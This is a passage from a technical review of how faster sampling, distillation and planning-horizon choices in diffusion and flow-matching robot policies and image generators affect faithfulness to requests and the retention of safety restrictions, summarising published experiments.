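| *1Step-WAM* (corrected first step) | 90.9 | 92.4 | 95.2 |

The best students lose less than one point, but their ranking is weak evidence about which training objective is better. When *1Step-WAM* added its filter to the competing methods on FastWAM, *SnapFlow* reached 91.3 and Flash-WAM 91.0, both slightly above *1Step-WAM*'s own score.

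The team also ran FastWAM from 10,000 noise draws with the same image, instruction and robot state. The actions had a variance of about 0.00001, so this teacher has practically one action for each combination of scene and instruction. Averaging over alternatives therefore can't explain why FastWAM loses 23 points when it samples in one step without distillation. The loss more likely comes from the network's error when its input is pure noise, as Pan and colleagues' comparison of one-step flow with regression also suggested. A student of this teacher has no alternatives to preserve, so its fidelity depends on whether it produces the teacher's action for each instruction.

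*SnapFlow* reports experiments on the four LIBERO suites, with 400 trials per method. π0.5 scored 97.75 percent in ten steps and 98.75 in one, a difference of four trials. π0 rose from 70.5 percent in ten steps to 81 in one. That gain is too large to be chance, but the π0 teacher was weak compared with the 94.2 percent that Fang and colleagues measured for π0 on the same suites. *SnapFlow* argues that a poorly trained network adds error at every step, so fewer steps can help.

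The published results for these methods nearly all measure task success. The closest thing to a test of faithfulness to requests is LIBERO-Goal, where a policy that ignored its instructions would score about 10 percent. On that suite, *1Step-WAM*'s students scored 95.4, 98.2 and 98.6 percent, and their teachers scored 96.0, 98.8 and 97.0. Scores this far above 10 percent show that the students use familiar instructions.

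Neither *1Step-WAM* nor *SnapFlow* reports results on a test such as LIBERO-CF, which uses unfamiliar instructions. *SnapFlow* reports success, action error on held-out data, latency and a demonstration on a humanoid robot. *1Step-WAM* compares its own method with Flash-WAM on success, latency and the number of trained parameters. *1Step-WAM* also describes One-Step Flow Policy, another 2026 method, as self-distillation, but does not test it.

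One reason to expect little change is that both *SnapFlow* and *1Step-WAM* freeze the part of the network that processes the instruction, so any habit or preference in that part stays the same. But the trained part has learned to copy the teacher only on the instructions in its training data, and its corrections could be wrong for other instructions. The same question remains open for training approaches that don't copy a many-step teacher, such as DreamZero-Flash and the minimal iterative policy.

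### Guidance built into the weights

Distillation can build guidance into the student. Guidance combines predictions made with and without the request. The teacher samples with guidance at a chosen scale, and the student learns to produce the guided result without a second prediction. In image generation, *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher that takes 56 passes, two for each of 28 steps, and a student that takes 4.

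The user can then no longer change the guidance scale. In the earlier example, the predictions for one entry of the Walker's plan were 0.4 without the request and 0.6 with it, and a guidance scale of 1.5 gave 0.9. A distilled student would output 0.9 directly. A scale of 3 would give 1.2, but calculating that requires the 0.4 and the 0.6, which the student doesn't produce. Applying guidance to the student would extrapolate from a prediction that the teacher had already extrapolated.

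The user can still change the request, but not how strongly the policy enforces it. For the Walker, this would prevent the user from raising the guidance scale when the robot is slow to switch to a new speed, or lowering it when the plans become physically impossible. A developer could keep the scale adjustable by making it an input and training the student at many scales, but the student would then have more to learn. Policies such as π0, which don't apply guidance to actions, are unaffected.

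### Where image generators lose their variety

Critics of distillation often object that the student drops alternative behaviors. The clearest evidence comes from image generators. Tang and colleagues generated ten images per prompt from different noise draws and scored how much they differed. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the teacher scored 0.269 and a four-step student trained by distribution matching scored 0.214.

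They then replaced only the student's first step with the seven teacher steps that cover the same stretch. The score rose to 0.312, higher than the teacher's. Evidently, the student's last three steps can preserve variety, and most of the loss happens in the first step.

The team's repair adds a small set of constants to the student's network that are active only in the first step, and trains them to match the teacher's average velocity in that step. This raised the score to 0.294. Wu, Li and colleagues instead prevent the loss during distillation. They train the student's first step to copy the teacher, using a squared error, and use distribution matching only for the later steps.

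Increasing variety can reduce agreement with the prompt. The repair lowered the CLIP score, an automatic measure of this agreement, from 0.344 to 0.340. The original distillation had lowered it more, from the teacher's 0.353 to 0.344. For another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, the repair raised both variety and agreement with the prompt.

Tang and colleagues also varied the guidance scale of the teacher that the repair imitates. On their scale, 1 means no guidance.

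| Teacher's guidance scale | Variety | Alignment with the prompt (CLIP) | Predicted human preference (PickScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.3383 | 22.32 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.3395 | 22.38 |
| 5 | 0.299 | 0.3407 | 22.43 |
| 7 | 0.295 | 0.3405 | 22.45 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.3409 | 22.47 |

Variety falls throughout, and alignment generally rises, though by less than 1 percent in total. The range is probably narrow because only the repair's target changed. The student being repaired was distilled from a teacher at scale 7 in every row. Distilling from scratch at different scales could have a larger effect.

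In controllers too, whoever picks the guidance scale for distillation sets the tradeoff between variety and faithfulness to the request for every later user. The first-step result may also apply to controllers. In Motus, the instruction also took effect very early, so a student that makes a poor first step could stop responding to the instruction, as these image generators stopped responding to noise. Running Ji and colleagues' instruction swap on a distilled student would test this.

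### Do robot policies have alternatives to lose?

A student can only lose alternatives that its teacher has. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested ordinary, undistilled diffusion policies on a version of Push-T where the block starts exactly backward, so turning it clockwise or counterclockwise works equally well. They trained ten policies on balanced data, with a mirror image of every demonstration in the same training batch, and ran each policy 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in the same direction in 97.6 percent of its runs. Eight of the ten policies never used the other direction, and the more common direction varied from one training run to the next.

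All seven tasks showed the same tendency. In two tasks with four valid strategies, one strategy never appeared. On a real humanoid robot, the policy always used the same arm, although the demonstrations were split evenly between the two arms.

The team built an ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations and ran it through the same sampler. It produced both directions about equally often, so the small number of steps did not cause the trained policies' lack of variety. From 256 noise draws, the ideal denoiser reached 174 different demonstrated movements, while the trained policies reached 2.6 on average because the trained network had almost stopped responding to the noise.

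Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to pairing noise with actions at random during training, which gives the network conflicting targets for similar inputs. When they matched each action with a nearby noise sample, the split on Push-T became 65 to 35. The humanoid used each arm half the time, but its success rates fell from 75 to 60 percent on one task and from 100 to 90 percent on the other.

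In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the loss of alternatives to sparse data, as Pan and colleagues did, because each exact observation comes with only one recorded action. On an artificial task with four valid options and 1,000 training examples, a policy trained with one action per observation used a single option each time. With 100 actions for each of 10 observations, it used all four evenly. With 100,000 examples, the difference disappeared. The two explanations are compatible, since changing either the pairing or the data restores the alternatives.

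The claim that distillation destroys alternative behaviors is well supported for image generators but often moot for robots. One exception is Push-T, where the Consistency Policy paper reported less variety after distillation, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note. To find out whether distillation has reduced a given policy's variety, an engineer has to compare the student with its teacher, not with the demonstrations.

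Distillation could improve on the demonstrations here, since a teacher can supply many actions for one observation, as in Dong, Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses 16. But if the teacher already produces only one behavior, those samples will be nearly identical.

A behavior missing from a policy reduces its fidelity only when someone asks for that behavior. A robot that always turns a block clockwise perfectly follows a request to turn the block around, but it may never be able to follow a request to turn it counterclockwise. Drawing more samples helps little. In Chew Chia and colleagues' test, going from 10 to 100 samples barely increased the number of options that the one-action policy reached.

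### When the teacher has had preference training

Developers often train a finished model further on human preferences or rewards, and distillation may not preserve the effects of that training. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on an image generator in *Qwen-Image-Flash*. They distilled four-step students by distribution matching, using a base teacher and a version of it with extra training on downstream tasks. With the further-trained teacher alone, the student improved at first, but then its images became distorted and matched their prompts less well. The team suspects that a four-step student has trouble approximating the distribution that the extra training produces.

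Their solution uses the base teacher for the first three steps and an equal mix of both teachers for the last step. The table gives average scores from two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5. The third row shows a student from the team's earlier experiment, which used only the base teacher and the same kind of prompts.

| Model | Steps | Gemini score | GPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base teacher | Many | 3.41 | 4.09 |
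| Improved teacher | Many | 3.74 | 4.26 |
| Student of the base teacher | 4 | 3.42 | 4.15 |
| Student of both teachers | 4 | 3.56 | 4.15 |

The student of both teachers keeps a little under half of the improvement when scored by Gemini, but does no better than the student trained without the improved teacher when scored by GPT. On prompts that ask for written text in the image, the improved teacher gained 0.33 points in Gemini's scoring, while the student of both teachers scored slightly below the base teacher. One possible explanation is that the early steps determine the content and the last step mostly refines it, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

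The choice of training prompts had an even larger effect. On prompts about written text, a student distilled only on such prompts scored 1.97, while one distilled only on portraits scored 3.12. A robot developer therefore can't assume that distilling only on the most important instructions will help.

These results are for images, and a controller's actions have far fewer dimensions, so the instability may not carry over. The risk of losing preference training does carry over, because the distillation losses give no special weight to what a developer added last. A robot that learned from feedback to carry cups level could lose that habit in distillation and still deliver every cup. Safety restrictions could be lost in the same way. A developer could avoid part of the problem by distilling first and then doing the preference training on the fast student, so that the final behavior isn't distilled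 again.

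## Planning less far ahead and acting longer between plans

A developer can also speed up a policy without changing how it samples. A shorter planning horizon reduces the computation per call, because the network generates fewer time steps. A longer execution horizon reduces the number of calls, because the robot carries out more of each plan before the next call. For example, suppose a policy plans 50 actions and executes 25. If it plans only 25 and executes them all, each call takes less computation but the number of calls stays the same. If it still plans 50 but executes them all, it makes half as many calls, each with the same computation as before.

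Planning less far ahead and acting longer between plans reduce fidelity for different reasons, though both can be described as changes to "chunk size". A plan can be too short to include what the user asked for, and a robot that acts on one plan for too long may keep following a request that the user has already replaced.

### What a plan has to contain

A single time step doesn't show the Walker's stride length, and a short plan may not either. Suppose one robot takes a half-metre stride every half second and another a one-metre stride every second. Both move at one metre per second, so both travel 20 centimetres in a 0.2-second plan. A scoring model given only this plan has little besides leg posture to tell them apart. Shortening the plan should therefore reduce faithfulness to requests about stride length before it affects requests about torso height, which is visible in a single time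 step.

A plan doesn't always need to contain the whole request, though. If the robot's observation shows how much of the request remains, the policy can follow it through a series of short plans. In *DiPLO*, Omar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to carry a box to a requested position and orientation. Each plan covers only 1.28 seconds, far too little to cross a room, but at every call the planner receives the remaining direction, distance and rotation from the box to its goal. The distance input is capped at one metre, so the planner receives the same distance and direction for a goal two metres away as for one five metres away in the same direction.

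In simulation, the team tested goals 0.5 to 5 metres from the robot's starting point, although the farthest goal in the demonstrations was 1.9 metres away. The box ended up within 15 centimetres and 30 degrees of its goal in 88 percent of trials. Because the request is the box's final pose, this success rate also measures faithfulness to the request.

### Rules about order

"Visit A, then B" is harder to follow when the robot plans in short segments, because its position doesn't show whether it has already been to A. *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) steers a diffusion planner with rules of this kind, written in temporal logic. This rule becomes $\Diamond(A \wedge \Diamond B)$, where $\Diamond$ means "eventually".

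To steer the sampler, they turn each rule into a score that is positive when the plan satisfies it. A point's score for a region, $\ell$, is the region's radius minus the distance to its center. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "eventually" takes the largest over the rest of the plan, so the rule becomes

$$f = \max_t\,\min\Big(\ell_A(t),\ \max_{t' \ge t}\,\ell_B(t')\Big)$$

At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished plan and shifts it in the direction that raises $f$. (The actual method uses smoothed versions of the minimum and maximum.)

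With a short plan, the move that scores highest can be in the wrong direction. For example, a robot might start at 0 on a line, with region A centered at −3 metres, region B at +6 metres, and a radius of 1 metre for each. If the plan is long enough for about 12 metres of travel, the robot can go to the center of A and then to the center of B, for a score of 1. If the plan allows only 2 metres, moving left toward A scores −5, because the robot never gets closer than 6 metres to B. Moving right scores −3, so the robot heads for B, which is the wrong region to visit first.

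The wording of the rule also matters. "Stay out of B until you have visited A" does not require reaching B afterward, so even the 2-metre plan scores better if it moves left.

Feng and colleagues varied the length of the plan in the smallest of their three mazes and found that longer plans satisfied the rules more often. They say this is because satisfying such rules requires travelling farther than simply going to a goal.

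The paper's main results compare steering with a directly computed score to steering with a score predicted by a trained network. The rules are random combinations of regions to visit and regions to avoid. The table gives the percentage of plans, and of executed runs, that satisfied the rule.

| Maze | Plan length (steps) | Direct score: plans | Direct score: runs | Trained network: plans | Trained network: runs |
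|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze | 256 | 83.8 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| Medium | 384 | 77.9 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Large | 512 | 73.8 | 32.6 | 66.9 | 47.4 |

The maze and the plan length change together, so these rows don't measure the effect of length. They do show that a plan can satisfy a rule that the robot then breaks. With the direct score in the Large maze, more than half of the satisfying plans fail this way. The low-level controller doesn't follow the plan exactly, and the walls make some rules impossible for the robot to satisfy even when the plan does.

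The robot also can't correct such errors by replanning, because the method generates the whole path once. If the robot did replan with the same rule after leaving A for B, the new plan wouldn't include the earlier visit, so the plan that scored best on the rule would go back to A. Someone would have to remove the completed part of the rule before each new plan, and Feng and colleagues leave replanning on partly completed rules to future work.

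They also ran plans on a robot dog in two rooms. One rule was to stay out of a narrow passageway until the robot had unloaded in the kitchen. An ordinary Diffuser planner, which receives no rule, reached the final goal in every trial but never satisfied the rule. The steered planner did both in 92 percent of trials in one room and 96 percent in the other. The team picked feasible plans for these trials beforehand, so a fresh plan would work less often than these percentages suggest.

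### Plans that have to end at the goal

Many goal-reaching planners fix the start of the plan at the robot's current state and the end at the goal. Oh, Jang and Lee (2026) point out in *HorizonFlow* that the planning horizon is then an assumed travel time. If it's too short, the planner has to cover the distance in impossible jumps, sometimes through walls. If it's too long, the planner fills the extra time with waiting or detours.

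To measure this, they ran Diffuser in a simulated maze with six planning horizons, from 64 to 384 steps, and six ranges of distance to the goal. They tested each combination on 100 pairs of start and goal, and the robot followed each plan without replanning. With short horizons the robot often failed to reach distant goals, and with long ones it took longer to reach nearby goals, so no single horizon suited both.

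Their own planner starts with only the current state and the goal, and inserts points between them while denoising the points it already has. The plan's length therefore depends on the route and isn't an input. They compared this planner with a version that predicts the length before planning. The table gives success rates in two very large mazes, one for a four-legged robot and one for a humanoid.

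| How the planner chooses a route | Four-legged robot (%) | Humanoid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the length first, samples one route | 15.7 | 2.7 |
| Generates length and route together, samples one | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| Same, keeps the shortest of 16 | 82.7 | 91.5 |
| Same, keeps the longest of 16 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

Keeping the shortest candidate route works well when the request is only to reach the goal. It would tend to discard routes that follow a request to move slowly or to pass through another room first, because those routes are usually longer.

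Chen, Hamed and colleagues (2025), in *Extendable Long-Horizon Planning via Hierarchical Multiscale Diffusion*, also found that matching the horizon to the distance helps a lot. Their planner works at several time scales and uses the distance to the goal to choose which scale to start from. With plans of up to 2,400 steps in a giant maze, it scored 245.4, while a variant that doesn't make this choice scored 94.0. The score rewards early arrival, so detours lower it.

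They noticed that the controller that follows the path could bring the robot to the goal even when the plan was very poor, which made arrival a flawed measure of the planner. They therefore let the controller run only near the goal. In a deployed robot, a good controller could likewise hide the damage from a badly chosen planning horizon, at least when the request concerns only the destination.

### When longer plans do worse

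The same paper's results on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, are weaker evidence for long plans than they appear. Diffuser averaged 52.4 when trained on segments of 5 time steps, 54.4 with 10, and 88.1 in the original setting. But the original setting also changes how Diffuser scores plans. Diffuser steers toward plans with a high predicted reward, and in the original setting that reward covers everything up to the end of the episode, not just a short segment. Diffuser can therefore favor a movement whose benefit comes long after the plan ends, so the jump to 88.1 can't be attributed to the planning horizon alone.

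Another experiment in the appendix changes less. Chen and colleagues trained Diffuser on real segments of different lengths from standard datasets and planned over the same length. The scores measure reward or completed subtasks.

| Task | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, average of three datasets | 54.4 | 42.5 | 35.9 |
| Hopper, average of three datasets | 41.9 | 46.6 | 40.2 |
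| Kitchen, "partial" dataset | 41.7 | 35.8 | 26.7 |

Longer plans scored lower on Walker2D, although most of the drop between 10-step and 20-step plans came from one of the three datasets, where the score fell from 58.1 to 24.9. Scores on the one-legged Hopper showed no clear trend.

Longer plans give the network more numbers to get right at once. Two-level planners reduce that number by first generating every fourth state and then filling in the gaps. When Chen and colleagues trained planners on 40-step paths stitched together from shorter segments, the ordinary planner averaged 41.9 on Walker2D, while two-level planners averaged 56.0 and 52.0. So at least part of the harm comes from generating the long plan in full detail.

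Unlike a generative policy, *HaM-World* (2026) searches over sequences of actions by simulating each one in a learned model. The model predicts each step from its own last prediction, so errors build up from one step to the next. On one task, the prediction error grew from 0.72 at three steps to 2.53 at seven. Increasing the planning horizon beyond 6 to 14 steps lowered the score on three of four tasks and took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Simulating one step after another makes long horizons slower here than in a diffusion planner, which processes all the time steps of a plan together.

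Such short plans work in *HaM-World* because the planner adds an estimate of all the reward that will come after the last planned step. For the humanoid with the box, the remaining distance to the goal serves the same purpose. Feng and colleagues' planner has neither, because it checks the rule only against the plan itself. This probably explains most of the disagreement about horizons. If the planner has other information about what happens after the plan ends, a short plan is enough, and extra length mostly adds errors. Otherwise, the plan has to contain the whole requested pattern.

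A developer can shorten a policy's plan by adding a second, coarser planner that supplies subgoals. Oh and colleagues' system plans a route of widely spaced subgoals, and a separate controller generates a few actions toward the next one. In the largest humanoid maze, the controller learned to plan only the first quarter of the way to its subgoal. Across nine navigation environments, the full system succeeded in 94.2 percent of trials, compared with 42.9 percent for a version without the two levels.

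### How long a new instruction waits

Lengthening the execution horizon leaves each plan as it was, but it delays the response to a new request. Suppose a robot executes 50 actions per second and 25 actions from each chunk, and computing a chunk takes 150 milliseconds. The controller computes each chunk while the robot executes the previous one, so a new call begins every half second. An instruction that arrives just after a call has begun misses it. It waits 0.5 seconds for the next call and another 0.15 for the result, or 0.65 seconds in all. If $n$ is the number of actions executed per chunk, $f$ the number per second and $L$ the computing time, then

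$$\text{longest wait} = \frac{n}{f} + L, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{n}{2f} + L$$

If the robot instead pauses while the network computes, the longest wait is 0.8 seconds, because the pause also delays the next call.

| Actions executed per chunk | Computing time (ms) | Longest wait (s) | Average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 150 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
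| 8 | 50 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

If the robot still executes 25 actions per chunk, cutting sampling time from 150 to 50 milliseconds shortens the longest wait by only 0.1 seconds. Keeping the slower sampler but executing 8 actions per chunk shortens it by 0.34 seconds. Eight is the minimum at 150 milliseconds, because with fewer the robot would run out of actions before the next chunk was ready. At 50 milliseconds, it can execute as few as 3. A faster sampler therefore improves responsiveness mainly by making a shorter execution horizon possible.

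The effect on faithfulness depends on how often the request changes. With an average wait of 0.4 seconds, a robot that gets a new target every 2 seconds spends 20 percent of its time following the old one. If the target changes once a minute, the share is under 1 percent. A single late response can still be serious. A robot moving at one metre per second travels up to 65 centimetres before it starts responding to "stop", unless a separate system handles that command.

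Some published settings imply longer waits, such as almost 1.2 seconds for *Any2Act*.

### Acting on an old plan

Even if the request stays the same, a robot that executes more of each plan has fewer chances to correct its errors. Oh and colleagues' controller normally executes one action and then replans. When they made it execute more of each planned chunk of actions, average success on the navigation tasks fell from 94.3 to 57.2 percent. Most of the loss came from the humanoid mazes and the largest maze for the four-legged robot, where small errors probably build up quickly. The request in these tasks is a position to reach, so the lower success rate means that outcomes match the request less often, though the cause is poorer control rather than a weaker response to the goal.

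Omar and colleagues' humanoid acts on each plan for much longer. In simulation it executes 56 of 64 planned frames, or 1.12 seconds, and the final version still succeeds in about 99 percent of box-carrying trials. Its plan describes how the body and the box should move, and a second network adjusts the joint targets 50 times per second to follow it. Oh and colleagues' controller sends its planned actions directly to the robot, so nothing corrects them until it plans again.

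The second network never receives the goal. If the user moved the goal just after a new plan began, this network would keep the robot balanced while it carried the box toward the old goal for about another second. Fast feedback can therefore make a long execution horizon look harmless in tests where the request stays the same. On the real robot, the planner can run up to 12.5 times per second, which would cut the longest wait for a plan that uses the new goal to about 0.16 seconds.

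Oh et al. and Omar et al. both kept the goal fixed during each run, so their success rates don't reflect the effect of responding late to a new goal. Dong et al. changed the Walker's targets partway through a run, but their controller replans after every action, so the execution horizon added almost no delay. To measure the delay, a tester would have to change the request at random points within a chunk and record how long the behavior takes to follow.

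### Replanning too often

The shortest execution horizon isn't always best for fidelity. Each call draws new noise, so a policy with more than one way of acting can switch between those ways from call to call. In the example of the robot passing a post, a robot that plans once and executes the whole plan passes on the requested side 90 percent of the time. If it draws ten independent plans on the way, all ten choose the requested side only 35 percent of the time. Otherwise, the robot may swerve back and forth, or hit the post if the last switch comes too late.

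Real policies should do better than this, because once the robot has moved a few centimetres to the right, its observations make continuing right more likely. Pan and colleagues also found that many trained robot policies choose the same side every time from the same starting position, which leaves no other side to switch to. Starting each plan from the previous one reduces the problem further.

Replanning can also make a policy repeat steps it has already completed, if the observation doesn't show that they were done. For example, a user may say "tap the table twice" to a robot whose policy sees only the current camera image. The scene looks the same after the first tap as before it, so a policy that replans at that moment may plan two more taps, and could go on tapping indefinitely. If one chunk contains both taps and the robot executes all of it, the robot taps exactly twice, as requested.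 For requests like this, a developer who shortens the execution horizon to make the robot more responsive also has to give the policy some memory of what it has done.

There is little direct evidence on replanning too often. Oh and colleagues varied how often their system chose a new route, relative to the fixed number of time steps between subgoals in the training data. On the navigation tasks, updating the route after anywhere from an eighth to half of that interval made almost no difference. Waiting for the full interval lowered success from 94.3 to 91.8 percent, possibly because the robot reached its subgoal before it got a new one. On some tasks where a robot arm moves objects, waiting longer helped slightly. Oh and colleagues suggest that frequent updates kept moving the target before the arm could reach it.

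## Whether faster sampling weakens safety restrictions

A single action can follow the user's request and break the developer's rules. For example, a developer might train a household robot not to put batteries on hot surfaces, and a user might then ask it to put a power bank on the stove. A robot that does so is faithful to the user but not to the developer. A speedup that makes a policy follow requests more closely can therefore make it less safe. If a speedup makes the policy clumsier instead, the policy can look safer, because a robot that drops the power bank before reaching the stove hasn't broken the rule.

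In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired each hazardous instruction with a harmless one that needs the same skill, such as putting the power bank on a tray, to distinguish refusal from inability. After they fine-tuned π0 on harmless tasks only, it completed 46.0 percent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 percent of the hazardous ones on a real robot arm. When they added an equal number of refusals to the training data, in which the arm approaches the objects and then returns to its starting pose, the rates were 47.4 and 0.4 percent. So a flow-matching policy can learn to refuse without getting worse at harmless tasks, and a speedup could damage this learned refusal.

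### The argument that speed erodes restrictions

The case for expecting damage has three premises:

1. Restrictions depend on computation that a speedup removes, so a policy with fewer steps enforces them less well.
2. Distillation losses don't protect restrictions, so a student can lose them.
3. Tests after a speedup don't look for lost restrictions, so developers deploy the faster policy anyway.

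### Restrictions that depend on the sampling steps

Premise 1 is most plausible where the sampler itself enforces the restriction. SafeDiffuser, as *CS-Pi* (2026) describes it, solves a small optimization problem at every denoising step to keep the plan in a safe region. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does something similar for π0.5. At each step, its method predicts whether the partly denoised actions would move the gripper into a known obstacle and, if so, makes the smallest correction that avoids this. Fewer steps mean fewer corrections, and the sampler moves further after each one. *ASAP* (2026) notes that guarantees for continuous sampling don't carry over to sampling in discrete steps, because a condition that holds at the start of a step may fail by the end of it.

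Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFlow*, measured the effect on planners in a simulated maze. The table gives the percentage of plans that satisfied every constraint.

| Planner | Default steps | Safe at default (%) | Safe at 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 200 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| SafeFlow | 200 | 96.5 | 53.0 |
| SafeDiffuser, RoSD version | 256 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| SafeDiffuser, ReSD version | 256 | 34.0 | 14.5 |
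| SafeDiffuser, TVSD version | 256 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| *PolyFlow* | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Two of the planners that were safe at their default settings become much less safe at 10 steps, but RoSD stays safe and plain flow matching becomes safer. *PolyFlow* avoids the problem by design. Its network outputs a direction and a fraction, and the sampler moves the plan that fraction of the way to the edge of the allowed region in that direction, so no step can cross the edge, however large.

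Many robot policies have no such mechanism and learn their limits only from the training data. Ma and colleagues also tested this case by training a plain flow-matching planner only on safe paths. With 100 or more sampling steps, 94.5 percent of its plans were safe, compared with 75.5 percent with 10 steps and none with one step. When the planner took fine steps for the first nine-tenths of the sampling process and then finished in a single jump, 79.0 percent were safe, so even one large step near the end makes unsafe plans more common.

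The drop at 10 steps may be partly due to the solver. This test used a Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the velocity several times per step, including at the end of the path, where the velocity formula divides by zero. In another test, 96.5 percent of the plans from a planner with the same safe data but less training were safe at 10 steps, apparently with a simpler solver.

The shape of the restriction also matters, because one-step sampling tends to average the possible actions. Averaging several permitted joint angles gives another permitted angle, but averaging two paths that pass a post on opposite sides gives a path that hits the post. Ma and colleagues prove that averaging is safe for any convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Using fewer sampling steps should therefore cause collisions with obstacles before it causes violations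 of simple limits, such as those on joint angles.

Real networks also break simple limits even without a speedup. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) set position limits at the extremes of the training data, so that every demonstration satisfied them, then fine-tuned π0.5 on those demonstrations. The policy stayed within the limits in 83.6 percent of time steps when lifting a pot, but in only 20.4 percent when placing a shoe. A developer who measured violations only after a speedup might blame the speedup for violations that occurred before it too.

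Training can also tie a restriction to particular steps. *PACT* (2026) trains safety constraints into a diffusion policy, which worked well when the constraints acted only on a few late denoising steps. Applying them to more steps often reduced both success and safety. A flow-matching sampler that takes two equal steps calls the network at the start and at the halfway point, so it would never call it at the late noise levels. A restriction trained only on late steps would still work only if its effect carried over to noisier inputs, which is possible because all the steps share weights.

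Premise 1 is false for restrictions that act outside the policy. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) puts a filter between the policy and the robot. The filter lowered the share of episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. Such a filter needs only the policy's output, so the number of sampling steps doesn't matter. But a collision filter can't detect hazards that don't involve a collision, such as a power bank placed on a stove. Chen, Gao and colleagues tried using a separate vision-language model to judge such cases. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but no hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

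### What happened to image generators

The most direct evidence on premise 2 comes from image generators. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) compared two slow teachers with their four-step students. The first teacher, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5), takes 28 steps. The model's developer trained its student with an adversarial loss and released it publicly. The second teacher, FLUX Dev, takes 50 steps, and Ziv and Sharif trained its student themselves using a form of shortcut training. They gave each model 1,000 prompts for sexual content, generated five images per prompt, and ran a detector for exposed body parts on the images.

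| Model | Full steps (%) | 16 steps (%) | Student, 4 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 32.3 |
| FLUX | 25.6 | 28.1 | 32.8 |

Cutting steps alone had a much smaller effect than distillation, and the SD3.5 difference could be due to chance. A second detector, which compares the whole image with a list of unsafe concepts, also flagged the students more often than their teachers (66.5 against 54.2 percent for SD3.5, and 70.7 against 61.1 percent for FLUX). But for FLUX, the share of prompts for which this detector flagged at least one of the five images fell from 85.7 to 84.2 percent with fewer steps.

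These models had no added restriction on sexual content in this comparison, and the prompts asked for it. The increase could therefore mean that the students followed the prompts more closely, not that they lost a safeguard. Guidance makes this explanation more likely. The FLUX student ran at a higher guidance scale than its teacher (5 versus 3.5), and the SD3.5 student has guidance built in at a strength its developer hasn't disclosed.

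The increase also doesn't extend to all forbidden content. On prompts for violence, a detector flagged 62.3 percent of the SD3.5 teacher's images and 56.4 percent of the student's. For FLUX, the share rose from 54.6 percent for the teacher to 59.7 percent for the student.

FLUX Schnell, another four-step model, also appears to be an exception for sexual content. The detector flagged 23.5 percent of its images, slightly less than the 25.6 percent for FLUX Dev. But the developer hasn't disclosed which model Schnell was distilled from, and it may not be FLUX Dev, so the comparison can't show the effect of distillation.

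### Removing a concept from a fast model

A closer parallel to a developer's restriction is concept erasure, which alters a finished model so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. The method called ESD does this by running guidance in reverse. It trains the prediction for the forbidden prompt toward

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{unconditioned}} - \eta\,(v_{\text{conditioned}} - v_{\text{unconditioned}})$$

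where $\eta$ sets the strength. If the prediction is 0.4 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, then $\eta = 1$ gives a target of 0.2. The difference in brackets is the concept direction, and the method pushes the model the opposite way.

Ziv and Sharif applied ESD, EraseAnything and UCE to both teachers and all three fast models. ESD and EraseAnything train the model, while UCE directly calculates a change to the layers that process the prompt. The table gives the percentage of images that the body-part detector still flagged. The last row shows DICE, Ziv and Sharif's own method, which they designed for fast models.

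| Erasure method | SD3.5 teacher | SD3.5 student | FLUX teacher | FLUX student | FLUX Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 17.9 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 | 18.2 |
| DICE | | 3.2 | | 5.3 | 4.6 |

Every older method leaves more flagged images in a student than in its teacher, partly because the students produced more of them before erasure. ESD leaves 34 percent of the original rate in the SD3.5 teacher and 47 percent in its student, so it is less effective on the student. For the FLUX pair, the figures are 22 and 26 percent, so most of the gap existed before erasure. UCE removes a slightly larger share of flagged images from the SD3.5 student than from its teacher.

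Changing the order of training didn't solve the problem. With EraseAnything, Ziv and Sharif also tried erasing the concept from the FLUX teacher before distilling it and, for both teacher-student pairs, copying the teacher's erasure weights into the student. Copying worked best, but no student became as safe as its erased teacher. Distillation can't weaken restrictions that are added afterward, but a fast student may be harder to train.

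### Why erasure works less well

One possible explanation is that training for speed and training for erasure pull the weights in opposite directions. To check this, Ziv and Sharif measured the angle between the two weight updates early in shortcut training. The average cosine was within 0.02 of zero, so the updates were almost perpendicular. They didn't test this for adversarial distillation, which takes much more compute.

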